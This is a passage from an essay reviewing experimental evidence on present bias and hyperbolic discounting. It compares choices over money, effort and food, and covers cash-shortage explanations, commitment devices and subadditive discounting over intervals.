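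The students chose when to receive money in some sessions and when to pay the laboratory in others. The researchers also varied whether students got cash at the start or had to draw on their own funds. The maximum a student could end up with was the same in every version, so an arbitrageur would have treated them all alike.

At zero interest, an arbitrageur who is receiving money takes it all at once, and one who is paying puts off the whole payment, because her savings earn something while she holds them. Of the students who were receiving money, 75 percent did this, compared with 14 percent of those who were paying. At the two highest rates, which exceed 1,700 percent a year, an arbitrageur moves all the income to the later date, but the students did so in fewer than 80 percent of their choices. A third of the 118 students in the analysis chose consistently enough to count as arbitrageurs.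 The share was 46 percent in the usual version, where students got cash at the start and chose when to receive more, and 24 percent in the version where they paid out of their own funds.

This is strong evidence against full arbitrage. Andreoni and colleagues also conclude that money is a valid reward for measuring time preference, but their results support this less well. They found no significant present bias in the usual version, but sizeable present bias among students who received $22 and chose when to pay it back. The estimate for that group alone is imprecise (p = 0.11), though present bias was significant in the pooled data. If present bias depends on whether an experimenter describes the same money as a receipt or a payment, no single discount function can account for it.

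The result for the usual version also complicates the comparison with Nairobi. The San Diego students showed little present bias, and delayed payment can't explain this because the transfers went through before they left the room. But the students were probably much less short of money than the Kenyans, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate bias.

People may also bracket partly. Alem, Loeser and Mahajan (2024), in *Intertemporal choice bracketing and the measurement of time preferences*, gave large cash transfers to randomly selected participants in Kenya. The transfers made them more patient when choosing between earlier and later money, so they were not ignoring their finances. But someone who considered all her options would have exploited the differences between these offers and an equivalent savings product, and participants did not.

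### Short of cash this week

A person who cannot borrow may have a good reason to take the $100. Suppose she does not discount at all, spends each payment when it arrives, and gets enjoyment

u(c) = (1 − e^(−ac))/a

from spending c in a week. The constant a sets how quickly further dollars lose their value. If she will spend b anyway, a payment of x adds e^(−ab)·(1 − e^(−ax))/a to her enjoyment. Let a be 0.01, and suppose that after payday she will spend $10 a week more than she does now. Measured in this week's terms, the $100 now adds 63.2 and the $110 next week adds 60.4, so she takes the $100. For the distant pair, both payments arrive after the increase and add 57.2 and 60.4, so she waits. Her choices show the static reversal although her δ is 1.

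*Hyperbolic Discounting and the Standard Model* (Noor, 2009) uses this formula to calculate how much spending would have to rise to explain Thaler's 1981 results for delays of a month, a year and ten years. The table gives the required increase in monthly spending for someone who does not discount.

| Source of the estimate of a | a | After a month | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
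| US consumption data | 0.124 | $0.70 | $1.40 | $1.40 |
| Gambles for large sums in a laboratory | 0.032 | $6.70 | $23.10 | $28.80 |
| Choices of car insurance | 0.0031 | $90 | $371 | $571 |

With the higher values of a, a trivial rise in spending can explain the answers Thaler's participants gave for a one-month delay, which seem to imply a discount rate of 345 percent a year. But Noor acknowledges that other studies, including some of people who own shares, find much lower values. Their results correspond to an a of about 0.001 for someone who spends $1,000 a month. The formula then requires her spending to rise by about $285 within a month and more than double within a year, which few participants can expect.

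Experiments may attract people who are short of money at the time. Noor cites a survey by Gal Zauberman and John Lynch in which 76 undergraduates compared their financial slack today and in a month. On a scale from 1 (much more today) to 10 (much more in a month), their average answer was 7. Expectations can also produce a dynamic reversal. Someone who is too optimistic about her finances in week ten will plan to wait for $110, then find herself short again and take the earlier $100.

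An exponential discounter could make almost any pattern of choices between dated payments, given the right forecast of spending, so researchers need separate evidence about people's finances. In Nairobi, the cash participants expected to have did not explain their choices. But in a 2016 study, Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang compared low-income people before and after payday and found more present bias over money before it. Present bias in choices about when to work did not differ significantly, according to Cohen and colleagues. A stable preference for the present should not weaken on payday, so some of the bias over money probably came from the shortage of cash.

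Dean and Sautmann studied 1,013 poor households in Mali for several weeks. Each week, the head of the household chose between an amount today, ranging from 50 to 400 CFA francs, and 300 francs (about $0.60) in a week. The researchers also recorded income, savings and spending. They assumed that borrowing becomes more expensive as a household's savings fall, and compared this case with free access to credit and with no access to credit. The table shows how a household's choices should change in each case, and what happened in Mali.

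| Situation | Higher savings | Unexpected income | Sudden need, such as illness | Higher spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the offer by itself, or borrows and saves freely | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Cannot borrow or save | no change | more patient | less patient | same as for income |
| Can borrow, but at a rising cost | more patient | more patient | less patient | either |
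| Households in Mali | more patient | more patient | less patient | less patient |

The results fit only the case of costly borrowing. Households were less patient when they spent more, mainly because of emergencies and spending on food and other necessities. An illness this week could therefore make a household choose a smaller payment today over a larger one later, but wait for the larger one when both payments were a week or more away.

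Costly borrowing can also hide a real present bias. In Dean and Sautmann's model, both lists then mostly reflect the cost of moving money between weeks, so a household with β below 1 may appear time consistent on average. If people could neither borrow nor save, they would have to spend money as they received it. The effects of good and bad weeks would average out, and comparing the two lists would reveal β. Experiments on money therefore measure time preferences best among people with no access to finance. The Nairobi participants did not quite fit that description, since they all used mobile money.

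Other studies disagree about how much finances matter. Erin Krupka and Melvin Stephens analysed the answers of 1,194 people from 1972 to 1974 and found that the interest people required fell when their income rose unexpectedly. Required interest rose by 35 percentage points over the whole period, which Krupka and Stephens attributed to inflation and tighter finances. Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, found no overall change in the choices of about 1,400 people over two years. Some individuals' choices changed, but the changes were unrelated to their circumstances as shown in tax records. Cash shortage evidently affects some groups' choices but does not explain all differences between people.

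### What money choices predict

Money measures can also be defended on practical grounds, because they predict how people behave elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues review a Swedish study that asked about 12,000 children at age 13 whether they would prefer $130 now or $1,300 in five years. The 13 percent who chose the $130 went on to do worse in education and earn less, and more of them died early. In a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, those who were more patient about money tended to save more. Meier and Sprenger found that Americans who were present-biased about money were more likely to have credit card debt, but that constant discount rates were unrelated to such debt.

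Choices over money are mostly only weakly related to behaviour such as exercise, smoking and saving. Christopher Chabris and colleagues examined 20 of these relationships. Money choices explained 0.5 percent of the variation between people in the median case, and about 10 percent when the researchers combined the behaviours into an index. These results do not show that money is a poor measure of patience, because any single habit has many causes, and age, gender and education predicted no better in the same data.

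But predictive success doesn't show that the measure captures a preference either. Cohen and colleagues point out that someone who trusts institutions or understands interest rates will wait for the larger payment and may also save more. Poverty could have a similar effect, because a child from a poor home has more use for $130 today and also faces worse prospects as an adult. The difference doesn't matter for forecasting who will save, but it does for deciding whether to help people wait, because someone who is short of cash needs a cheaper loan more than help with self-control.

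Alem and colleagues have evidence that preference plays some part. They report that the predictive power of money choices comes mainly from people who bracket narrowly, whose answers should depend least on their finances. A savings experiment in the Philippines by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin also suggests a role for preference. People whose answers about hypothetical money were more impatient in the short run than in the long run were 12.5 percentage points more likely to open an account that locked up their savings. The effect was smaller for answers about rice and ice cream. If these people had looked present-biased only because they were short of cash, they would have had good reason to avoid such an account. The result was only marginally significant, but it is what one would expect of people who know they are tempted to spend.

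## Present bias over effort and consumption compared with money

People can save or borrow money, but they can't save or borrow an hour of typing. Typing is tiresome while people do it, and food is enjoyable while they eat it. Economists testing for present bias have therefore begun to offer people chores and food as well as money.

The running example reverses for a chore, because an impatient person puts costs off. Suppose she must copy out 20 lines of text today or 22 in a week, and every line is equally tedious. With β = 0.9 and no other discounting, next week's 22 lines count as 19.8 today, so she accepts two extra lines to avoid working now. If the choice is between 20 lines in ten weeks and 22 in eleven, she compares 18 with 19.8 and picks the 20.

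Copying work has no market interest rate that could guide a participant's choices, and the researcher knows when she does the work. She may still postpone it for reasons other than present bias, such as being busier today than she expected or doubting that she will ever have to do next week's work.

### Seven weeks of Greek letters and Tetris

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Working Over Time* by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), which appeared in a journal in 2015. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks and gave them two jobs, copying rows of blurred Greek letters by clicking on an on-screen keyboard and completing rows in a game of Tetris. Each task in either job took just under a minute. Participants who finished everything received $100 in the last week, and those who did not were due only $10, so their pay did not depend on when they worked.

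In week 1, participants came to the laboratory and divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. In week 2, they logged in remotely and divided the same tasks again, without seeing their earlier answers. The computer then drew one of their 20 decisions, and they had to do the work it specified. Before making any choice, they did ten compulsory tasks of each job, so they had to log in every week whatever they chose, and they always had a recent reminder of how dull the work was.

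For each job, participants chose at five exchange rates R, subject to

e₁ + R·e₂ = 50

where e₁ and e₂ are the tasks done in the earlier and later weeks. When R is 0.5, each task done early removes two later ones. Augenblick and colleagues assumed that a participant minimises (e₁ + 10)^γ + D·(e₂ + 10)^γ, where the tens are the compulsory tasks, γ sets how quickly further tasks become more burdensome, and D is the weight of the later week. The best division then satisfies

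((e₁ + 10)/(e₂ + 10))^(γ − 1) = D/R

In week 1 both dates are in the future, so β cancels and D is the ordinary one-week discount factor. In week 2 the earlier work is immediate, so D is β times that factor. Participants' responses to changes in R identify γ, and the difference between a participant's two answers at the same R identifies β.

The 80 people in the main analysis planned an average of 26.6 tasks for the earlier week but chose 24.1 when it arrived, about 9 percent fewer. The estimated β was 0.900 for the Greek letters, 0.877 for Tetris and 0.888 for the two combined, with γ close to 1.6 and almost no other discounting. At an exchange rate of one to one, someone with these values would plan 25 tasks for each week and then do only 21 or 22 in the first.

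The same people also divided $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, at interest rates of up to 43 percent, during their laboratory visits in weeks 1 and 4. The researchers paid in cash on the spot, with at least $5 on each date. For the 75 people with complete answers, β was 0.974 using all the choices and 0.988 using only the three-week delays. Only the first figure is significantly below 1, but both are significantly higher than the β for effort. Because people received the cash immediately, slow payment cannot explain why they showed so little present bias, though it might for Andreoni and Sprenger's students in San Diego.

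People also divided the two budgets differently. They put everything on one date in 86 percent of their choices over money, but in only 31 percent of their choices over work. One would expect this if they could spend a dollar whenever they liked but felt the difference between a light week of work and a heavy one.

Participants' estimated present bias over work was almost uncorrelated with their estimated present bias over money (−0.05). Each estimate rests on few choices, so noise may hide a real relationship. When the researchers added data from later weeks and classified people only as present-biased or not, the correlation between the work and money classifications was 0.24.

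### Who wants to be held to a plan

In week 4 the participants began a second round. In the first round, the draw had selected their later decisions nine times out of ten. This time they could choose to make their advance decisions more likely to count. This option is a commitment device, because anyone who takes it will probably have to do the work as planned.

When the device was free, 47 of the 80 participants took it. Those 47 had cut their immediate work by an average of 3.6 tasks in the first round, compared with 0.9 for those who preferred flexibility. Their β over effort was 0.835, compared with 0.965 for the others. Their β over money was slightly lower, at 0.981 compared with 0.999, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

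This link is the strongest part of the evidence. People who expect to give in to an impulse have a reason to bind themselves to a plan. People who change a plan because they learned something new should want to stay free to change it, and those who made a mistake in planning have no reason to commit to the plan. Augenblick and colleagues therefore read the demand for commitment as a sign that the revisions came from present bias and that participants were partly aware of it.

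The evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests, though. Of the 80 participants, 47 took the device, not far above the 40 or so expected if everyone had been indifferent and picked at random. Only 9 percent still wanted it at a price of 25 cents, but this low demand is less informative than it seems, because the average revision moved only about two minutes of work. A more serious problem is that the revisions shrank. They averaged 1.6 tasks over both rounds, which implies only about 0.7 in the second. In that round, people who took the device still revised towards less immediate work, while the others on average no longer did. Practice may have reduced the bias, or the offer of commitment may have changed how carefully people chose.

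### What else changed between plan and revision

The participants planned their work in a laboratory and revised the plan somewhere else a week later. A person may promise more work in front of an experimenter than she would alone at home, even if she is not present-biased. Halevy's tutorial experiment avoided this problem because students made both sets of choices in the same classroom.

The odds that a decision would count also changed, from 1 in 100 for each advance decision to 9 in 100 for each decision on the day. Reddinger found more present bias when choices were likely to count, so part of the 9 percent may reflect this change. Participants may also have answered carelessly because their answers would probably not count, but carelessness alone would not lead them to plan too much early work rather than too little.

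Augenblick and colleagues considered unforeseen demands on people's time. On average, participants made their second set of decisions about eight hours before the midnight deadline, and only 8 of the 80 left it to the last two hours, which suggests that few were physically short of time. The researchers also simulated people who do not know in advance how burdensome the work will be. In most of these simulations, the uncertainty raised the estimate of β, which would mean that the true bias is larger than measured. However, Strack and Taubinsky showed that other assumptions about what people learn push the estimate the opposite way. Based on their revisions, 56 percent of participants were classed as present-biased over effort and 29 percent as favouring the future.

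People can also reschedule their leisure. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, point out that an hour of work for an experimenter may displace an hour of housework or study instead of an hour of rest. They call this the counterpart of arbitrage with money. A student who types for 20 minutes today and leaves the laundry until next week has not had a harder day, so researchers can't tell from the date of the typing when she bore the effort.

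If people could freely exchange chores between weeks, they would do all the tasks in whichever week required fewer. The low share of all-or-nothing divisions suggests that most could not. Free exchange would also tend to hide a preference for the present rather than create one. Limited exchange is a bigger problem, because by the time somebody logs in, most of her day may already be committed, while next week is still open. Twenty minutes of work may then be a greater burden today than next week, much as $100 is worth more to someone who is short of cash. She would have a good reason to postpone the work, and she might not foresee this when planning if she tends to expect future weeks to be emptier than they turn out to be.

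### Forecasts that are too industrious

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked 100 participants over seven weeks how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, both immediately and on future dates. Participants wanted 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks in the present than on any future date, which gives a β of 0.83. They also predicted how much immediate work they would choose later. Their predictions were close to what someone with no present bias would do, and the estimates imply that they understood at most 24 percent of their own bias.

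Because participants traded work against money, ordinary news about a busy or quiet week should average out, as Strack and Taubinsky require, but a systematic error would not. If participants all overestimate their future free time, they will plan too much work and predict that they will do too much, just as people who overlook their present bias would. A more realistic calendar would be enough to help people who misjudge their free time, but not people who overlook their present bias.

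Tiredness also affects these choices. Augenblick and Rabin report that people wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when they chose just after finishing some than when they chose beforehand. They call this projection bias, meaning that people use how they feel now to predict how they will feel later. A researcher who asked about today's work after a session and about next week's work before one would mistake fatigue for present bias. The compulsory tasks at Berkeley guarded against this by making everyone equally tired before each decision.

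The low awareness of present bias that Augenblick and Rabin found is hard to reconcile with 59 percent of people choosing commitment, unless many of them were close to indifferent. It is consistent with their reluctance to pay 25 cents for commitment. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a 2024 study by Fedyk expected others to behave as if β were 0.87, close to the actual 0.82 to 0.86, but expected no present bias in themselves.

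How long "now" lasts matters for all these comparisons. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) describes a 2018 study in which Ned Augenblick varied how soon the first payoff would arrive. He found that a delay of a few hours reduced present bias substantially, as it seemed to in Nairobi. Laibson's function gives one weight to the whole first period, so a researcher who sets that period at a day will average over a steep early fall in value. If a few hours weaken the bias, work that starts at once is not comparable with money that arrives later that day.

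### Separating the two in one experiment

Most effort experiments pay participants only after all the work is done, so researchers can measure the effect of making work immediate but not the effect of making payment immediate. Cerrone and colleagues varied both. Of the 138 people they recruited through the online research platform Prolific, 115 completed the study. On each of three consecutive days, participants chose how much transcription to do that day and on each remaining day, at rates from 1p to 9p per job. Each additional job was longer, with five transcriptions in the fifth job and ten in the tenth. All earnings arrived on the third evening.

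The researchers measured present bias over effort by comparing the work people chose for the same day with the work they chose for later days. They measured present bias over money by comparing the same-day work people chose on the third day, when payment was due that evening, with the same-day work they chose on the first two days, when payment was further off. Someone with a present bias over money should be most willing to work on the third day.

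Participants chose 14 percent fewer tasks for the same day than for a future one, while the date of payment changed their choices by only about 1 percent. Estimating the ordinary discount factor δ from the data gives a β of 0.70 for effort and 0.95 for money, and setting δ to 1 gives 0.79 and 1.09. In both cases β is about a quarter lower for effort than for money, so the relative gap depends less on the assumption about δ than either estimate does. A statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that β is the same for both (p < 0.01).

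The finding about money is weaker than the one about effort. Even the most immediate payment arrived hours after the choice, and that delay may have removed much of any bias. Participants also earned only about 35p a day from their chosen tasks, compared with £9 in fixed fees that they received the same evening regardless. Payment was close only on the third day, when boredom with the study could have hidden a greater eagerness to earn.

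Some choices in the analysis probably lowered the estimate for effort. Cerrone and colleagues kept 80 of the 108 people with complete data, dropping those whose answers never varied and then those who most often broke certain consistency rules. One rule was not to choose less work for a later day than for an earlier one. But someone who likes to get chores over with will break that rule on purpose, and dropping such people makes the rest look more present-biased. The odds were uneven here as well, since a choice on the first day about that day's work had a 1 in 5 chance of counting, while a choice about work on the third day had a 1 in 15 chance.

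Cerrone and colleagues' participants were more aware of their present bias than Augenblick and Rabin's. They predicted that they would choose 10 percent fewer tasks for the same day, and they actually chose 14 percent fewer. The difference was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with full awareness. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that their participants were more aware because tomorrow's choices are easier to forecast than next week's.

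Unlike the Berkeley experiment, this one found a strong correlation, 0.77, between a person's β for effort and their β for money. Part of the correlation may come from the method, because both estimates depend on how much work the person chose to do immediately on the first two days. Someone who happened to be busy then would look less willing to work now than later and less willing to work for distant pay, which would lower both estimates.

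### The average gap across studies

Imai and colleagues collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used convex time budgets. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely. Many studies could not distinguish β from 1, while those that could nearly always found it to be below 1. The type of reward, money or something else, accounted for more of the variation than any other feature. In studies that used money, estimates also depended on how long people waited for the payment described as immediate.

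Published estimates may exaggerate the bias if researchers are less likely to report a β near 1. A small, imprecise study has to find a strong bias for the result to be statistically significant, so if imprecise studies report stronger bias than precise ones, some null results have probably gone unreported. The published version of the meta-analysis (2021) reports modest signs of selective reporting. Correcting for it weakened the difference between money and other rewards.

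Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) found a clearer gap in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which covered 86 studies. They estimate β for money at 0.938 (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting. For other rewards, they estimate it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no sign of selective reporting. Present bias is stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for rewards such as food.

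The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to. Imai and colleagues considered only one experimental method, and the alternative to money in their studies was mostly effort. Of the 36 studies with estimates, 29 used money and 8 used effort. If effort lies between money and consumption, comparing money with effort will show a smaller gap than comparing money with consumption. The result will also be more vulnerable to a correction because so few studies used effort.

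The average β for money, 0.938, does not produce the reversal in the running example. It makes the $110 in a week worth $103.2 now, so a person with no other discounting would wait in both the near and the distant choice. Someone who takes the $100 must therefore have another reason, such as doubt about the payment, or a much stronger present bias over money than average. With a β of 0.750, a person would take a treat now over one almost a third larger next week.

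### Students who treated money like food

Results may differ between studies because of who took part as well as which reward was offered, so it helps to offer the same people several rewards. Cheung and colleagues did this with 697 students at four high schools in Guiyang, China, most of them about 16 and from poorer families. In week 1, the students divided money, healthy food and unhealthy food between weeks 2 and 5. They chose again in week 2, when the earlier rewards were available that day. The sessions took place during lessons, at the same time of day each week, and no students dropped out.

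Students showed present bias for both money and food, and it was slightly stronger for money. The estimated β was 0.65 for money, 0.69 for healthy food and 0.71 for unhealthy food. If arbitrage were hiding a general present bias, the bias should have appeared only for food. Students who were more biased about one reward also tended to be more biased about the others, with correlations from 0.47 to 0.60. Those with a stronger present bias over money or healthy food were more likely to drink alcohol and had lower grades.

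These estimates may overstate the typical student's present bias. When the earlier date arrived, the median student chose only 4 percent more money and 2 percent more food for that date than they had chosen in advance. The β of 0.65 comes from fitting a single value to all the students' choices, and a minority who revised heavily may have pulled it down.

| Source | People or studies | β for money | β for other rewards |
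|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 80 (75 for money) | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.88 to 0.90 (effort) |
| Augenblick and Rabin | 100 | not separated | 0.83 (effort) |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 80 | 0.95 to 1.09 | 0.70 to 0.79 (effort) |
| Cheung and colleagues, Guiyang | 697 | 0.65 | 0.69 and 0.71 (food) |
| Cheung and colleagues, meta-analysis | 86 studies | 0.938 | 0.750 |

The Guiyang result fits the idea that the gap comes from what people can do with money. A Berkeley student with a bank account can take the larger payment and spend from her savings in the meantime. A 16-year-old from a poor family probably cannot, so for her money today is much more like a snack today. This explanation agrees with Dean and Sautmann's model and with the present bias that poor people in Nairobi show over immediate money.

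Poverty could also produce this pattern by leaving people short of cash when the earlier date arrives. A foreseeable shortage would not matter in Guiyang, because students would already have allowed for it when dividing the money in week 1. An unexpected shortage would matter, but unexpected windfalls should roughly balance such shortages unless the students were too optimistic. A shortage of cash also would not explain a similar bias over food, at least among students who had enough to eat. The payday study, however, supports the cash-shortage explanation for American adults, since being short of cash made them look more present-biased over money but not over work. Both effects are probably real, and their relative importance may differ between groups.

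It is less certain whether effort is the right standard for judging measurements made with money. Augenblick and colleagues note that people may want to get a single painful experience over with, or to save up a single pleasure, and β below 1 predicts neither. Someone who postpones tedious typing may still go to the dentist early. A β estimated from transcribing Greek letters therefore describes how people schedule a dull, divisible chore, and there is no reason to expect exactly the same β for cigarettes or pensions.

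Still, the gap makes it hard to dismiss present bias as a product of poor experiments on money. People show the bias even when they cannot save or borrow the reward and do not have to cash a cheque, and at Berkeley it was strongest among those who asked to be held to their plans. A near-zero bias over money among students with savings is therefore weak evidence that they would stick to a diet or start an essay on time, and a person's delay in starting an essay is weak evidence of why she took the $100.

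## Discounting that depends on the length of the interval

Much of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from studies that find lower annual discount rates over longer delays, as Thaler's 1981 study did, rather than from preference reversals. But one payment in these studies is always immediate, so a longer delay is also a longer interval between the two payments. People may discount a distant month less because it is distant or because it is part of a long interval.

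Suppose a person treats $100 in twelve months as worth $80 now, $100 in six months as worth $85 now, and $100 in twelve months as worth $85 in six months. Her discount factor is 0.85 for each half of the year, which multiplies to about 0.72 for the whole year, but she gave the whole year 0.80. This is subadditive discounting, in which a person discounts an interval more in total when she judges it in parts than when she judges it whole.

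An experimenter who asks her only about delays that start today will find discount factors of 0.85 for six months and 0.80 for twelve. These imply annual rates of 38 and 25 percent, so her discount rate appears to fall with delay. If the experimenter fits Laibson's function with six months as the period, β is 0.90 and δ is 0.94. The fitted function implies that she discounts the second half of the year by 6 percent, but she discounts it by 15 percent, the same as the first half, so her discounting does not depend on whether the interval starts today.

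No discount function can describe her. Under any function D, the factor for the interval between two delays is the ratio of their weights, and

D(6)/D(0) × D(12)/D(6) = D(12)/D(0)

so the halves must multiply to the whole. This is as true of the hyperbola as of the exponential function.

### Equal intervals at different distances

To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs to measure discounting over at least two intervals of the same length that start at different times. Measuring it over the whole interval they make up as well tests directly for subadditivity.

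The psychologist Daniel Read ran three choice experiments to find out whether subadditivity could account for declining impatience. Read (2001), in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, reports strong subadditivity in all three and no sign that impatience declined with delay. As Scholten and Read (2006), in *Discounting by Intervals*, describe it, Read's model gives an interval of length L the factor

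exp(−k·L^s), with s between 0 and 1

where k sets how steeply people discount and s how much less each month counts when it belongs to a longer interval. With L in years, k = 0.22 and s = 0.46 approximately reproduce the factors of 0.85 and 0.80. If every interval starts today, L is simply the delay t, and the formula becomes an ordinary discount function with a falling rate. Questions about delays from today therefore can't show whether Read's model or a hyperbolic one is right.

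Read's participants chose between options, but people might answer differently when asked to name a matching amount. Read and Roelofsma (*Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, 2003) found strong subadditivity with matching too. They also found weak evidence that people were more patient about later intervals, but thought subadditivity alone might explain it.

Most of this early work used students and hypothetical money. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2012), in *Interpreting Time Horizon Effects in Inter-Temporal Choice*, used real money and two samples representative of German adults. Interviewers visited 500 people at home in 2005 and gave each person three choice lists in random order. On each list, the person chose between €100 at the start of an interval and a larger sum at the end. The intervals were the next six months, the six months after that, and the whole year. One participant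 in seven received a payment by post.

The median participant wanted €119 to wait through the first half of the year and €120 to wait through the second. At those rates, the demand for waiting the whole year should be about €143, but the median was €129. The table converts these amounts into annual rates and compares them with three kinds of discounting.

| | Months 0 to 6 | Months 6 to 12 | Months 0 to 12 |
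|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 0.80 a year | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.35 a year | 38% | 32% | 35% |
| Subadditive, 0.85 for each half and 0.80 for the whole | 38% | 38% | 25% |
| Median German participant | 42% | 44% | 29% |

A researcher who had used only two of the three lists would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Comparing the first half of the year with the whole year suggests hyperbolic discounting, while comparing the two halves suggests a constant rate. Comparing the second half with the whole year suggests that people become more impatient about later dates. Dohmen and colleagues think hyperbolic discounting looked better supported than it was partly because early researchers preferred to compare delays that started today.

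Their second sample, of 1,503 people, gave similar results with €200. Among the 526 who judged both the coming month and a month starting a year later, the discount rate was practically the same for both months. Among others who judged the coming month and the coming year, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the month.

Individuals also showed this pattern, so it was not just a result of averaging over different people. Nearly half of the participants Dohmen and colleagues could classify in the first sample were more impatient about each half of the year than about the whole. Only about a third fitted any discount function, divided almost evenly between constant, falling and rising rates. Some of the rest may have made small errors on the lists. When the researchers treated rates that might differ by up to 15 percentage points as equal, 39 percent qualified as constant discounters,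 but 46 percent still fitted no discount function.

The researchers also considered whether people demanded too little for the whole year because each additional euro was worth less to them. This would explain the result only if the value of additional euros fell implausibly fast. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, the usual measure of this decline, would have to be 35, but estimates from choices between gambles for similar sums are between 0.55 and 0.75.

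Because all payments came by post, the earliest arrived up to two days after the interview. The experiment therefore could not detect a present bias that applies only to money received immediately, which is the usual drawback of a front-end delay. But such a bias would have left the three rates equal, so it can't explain the difference between the halves and the whole.

Dohmen and colleagues also compared the choices with smoking, drinking, overdrawn bank accounts and other habits that may reflect poor self-control. If a falling discount rate causes such problems, people with a rising rate should have fewer of them than constant discounters. But people with falling rates and people with rising rates both differed from constant discounters in the same direction, and only slightly. A person's average discount rate predicted these habits better than whether the rate rose or fell, which is some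 reason to doubt that the shape of the curve measures self-control.

### One week, three weeks, seventeen weeks

Subadditivity can reverse when the intervals are very short. Scholten and Read gave 120 students at the London School of Economics hypothetical choices among £500 in one week, £525 in two, £550 in three and £575 in four. They expected some students to accept £25 for each wait of a week but refuse £75 for a single wait of three weeks. These students would be showing superadditive discounting, because they would discount the whole interval more than its parts combined.

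The evidence from this experiment is thin. Most students always chose the earlier sum or always chose the later one, and 84 gave answers consistent with a single ranking of the four options. Twelve were superadditive and five subadditive, whereas chance would produce about seven and five among inconsistent answers (p = 0.06).

A second experiment, again with hypothetical money, measured the effect more precisely. A computer adjusted the amounts until each student was close to indifferent between £500 at the start of an interval and a larger sum at the end. The table gives the average answers of 42 students for five of the nine intervals.

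| Interval | Starts in | Sum at the end worth £500 at the start | Rate per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 week | £542 | 8.5% |
| 1 week | 15 weeks | £523 | 4.6% |
| 3 weeks | 1 week | £679 | 10.7% |
| 3 weeks | 15 weeks | £599 | 6.2% |
| 17 weeks | 1 week | £1,029 | 4.3% |

The students wanted £679 to wait through the three early weeks as a single interval, but their answers for the same weeks, taken one week at a time, compound to only £611. Over 17 weeks the weekly discount rate was much lower, so the rate first rose and then fell as the interval grew.

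Scholten and Read excluded seven students who at least once asked for more to wait through a short interval than through a longer one containing it. Such answers may be mistakes, but they are also an extreme form of subadditivity, so excluding these students made superadditivity easier to find and may have exaggerated it.

How short an interval must be for the reversal to occur probably depends on the amount of money, since a week may seem trivial compared with £25 but not with a much smaller sum. In an earlier study by Peter Roelofsma and Read, participants earned one Dutch guilder, about a third of a pound, for each further wait of one to three weeks, and the results were subadditive.

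To cover all these effects, Scholten and Read propose that the factor for the interval between payments s and t weeks away is

[1 + a·(t^c − s^c)^m]^(−r/a)

When c is below 1, a week's delay reduces value less the later it starts, as in hyperbolic discounting. When m is above 1, discounting is superadditive over very short intervals, and when a is positive, it is subadditive over long ones. The constant r sets the overall steepness. The fitted values were 0.77 for c, 2.07 for m, 1.69 for a and 0.25 for r. The formula fits the averages almost perfectly, but this is a weak test because it has four constants and there are only nine averages. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010) argue that the underlying theory is inconsistent and suggest a repair.

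### Impatience that declines even over equal intervals

The same experiment contains some of the better evidence for a falling discount rate. On average, the students wanted £542 to wait through a week starting in one week, but only £523 if it started in 15 weeks. They were also more patient about the later three-week interval, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). Someone who gave these average answers would refuse an extra £30 to wait through the early week but accept it for the late one. Neither interval length nor immediacy can explain this reversal, since the two intervals were equally long and every payment was at least a week away.

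This is hard to reconcile with the German result that people discounted the coming month and a month a year later alike. The range of the lists may explain the difference. In the German comparison, the lists stopped at an annual rate of 100 percent, which is less than €15 for waiting a month for €200. The London students asked for an average of £179 to wait three weeks for £500. If some Germans were that impatient, they would have taken the earlier sum on every line of both lists, and the lists would have missed any difference in how they discounted the two months. But the London students might have asked for less if the money had been real.

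Earlier studies also disagreed about whether people discount more over an interval that begins sooner. Scholten and Read list three that found this, including Keren and Roelofsma's, and five that did not find it reliably. They add that the three positive results show only an extra preference for immediate rewards. But every relevant study found an effect of interval length.

### Which evidence survives

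In the running example, the payments are one week apart in both choices. A person who discounts only by interval length applies the same factor to the $110 each time, so she cannot reverse her preference. With Read's formula and the constants above, the $110 is worth about $106 at the date of the $100, and she waits in both cases. If she discounts more steeply, she may take the $100 in both cases. She also has no reason to change her mind in week ten, because the interval will still be a week.

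Subadditivity does help with another oddity of the near choice, because it allows high impatience over a week without absurd impatience over a year. An exponential discounter who takes the $100 would sell a claim to $10,000 next year for about $70. Under Read's formula with s = 0.46, someone who only just prefers the $100 would want about $5,600 for the claim.

Interval length most weakens the kind of evidence Thaler collected, in which the annual rate falls as the delay from today grows, because it could produce that entire pattern. It doesn't affect evidence from equal intervals, though that evidence may have other problems. The reversals found by Keren and Roelofsma and by Halevy are unaffected because both choices involved intervals of the same length. The revised plans at Berkeley and in Guiyang are also unaffected, because the two dates stayed the same. Most of these results concern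 rewards or work available at once, so they support a β below 1 better than they support a rate that keeps falling for months.

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) reach a similar conclusion about method in *Complexity and Time*. They find a falling rate even in calculations that involve no delay. They recommend that researchers measure present bias over money by moving both payments later by the same amount, because they argue that error too easily distorts the shape of a curve fitted to different delays.

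### Why no ranking of dated rewards fits

Suppose a person applies a discount factor of 0.85 to each half-year but 0.80 to the whole year, and can choose between $76 now, $87 in six months and $100 in twelve months.

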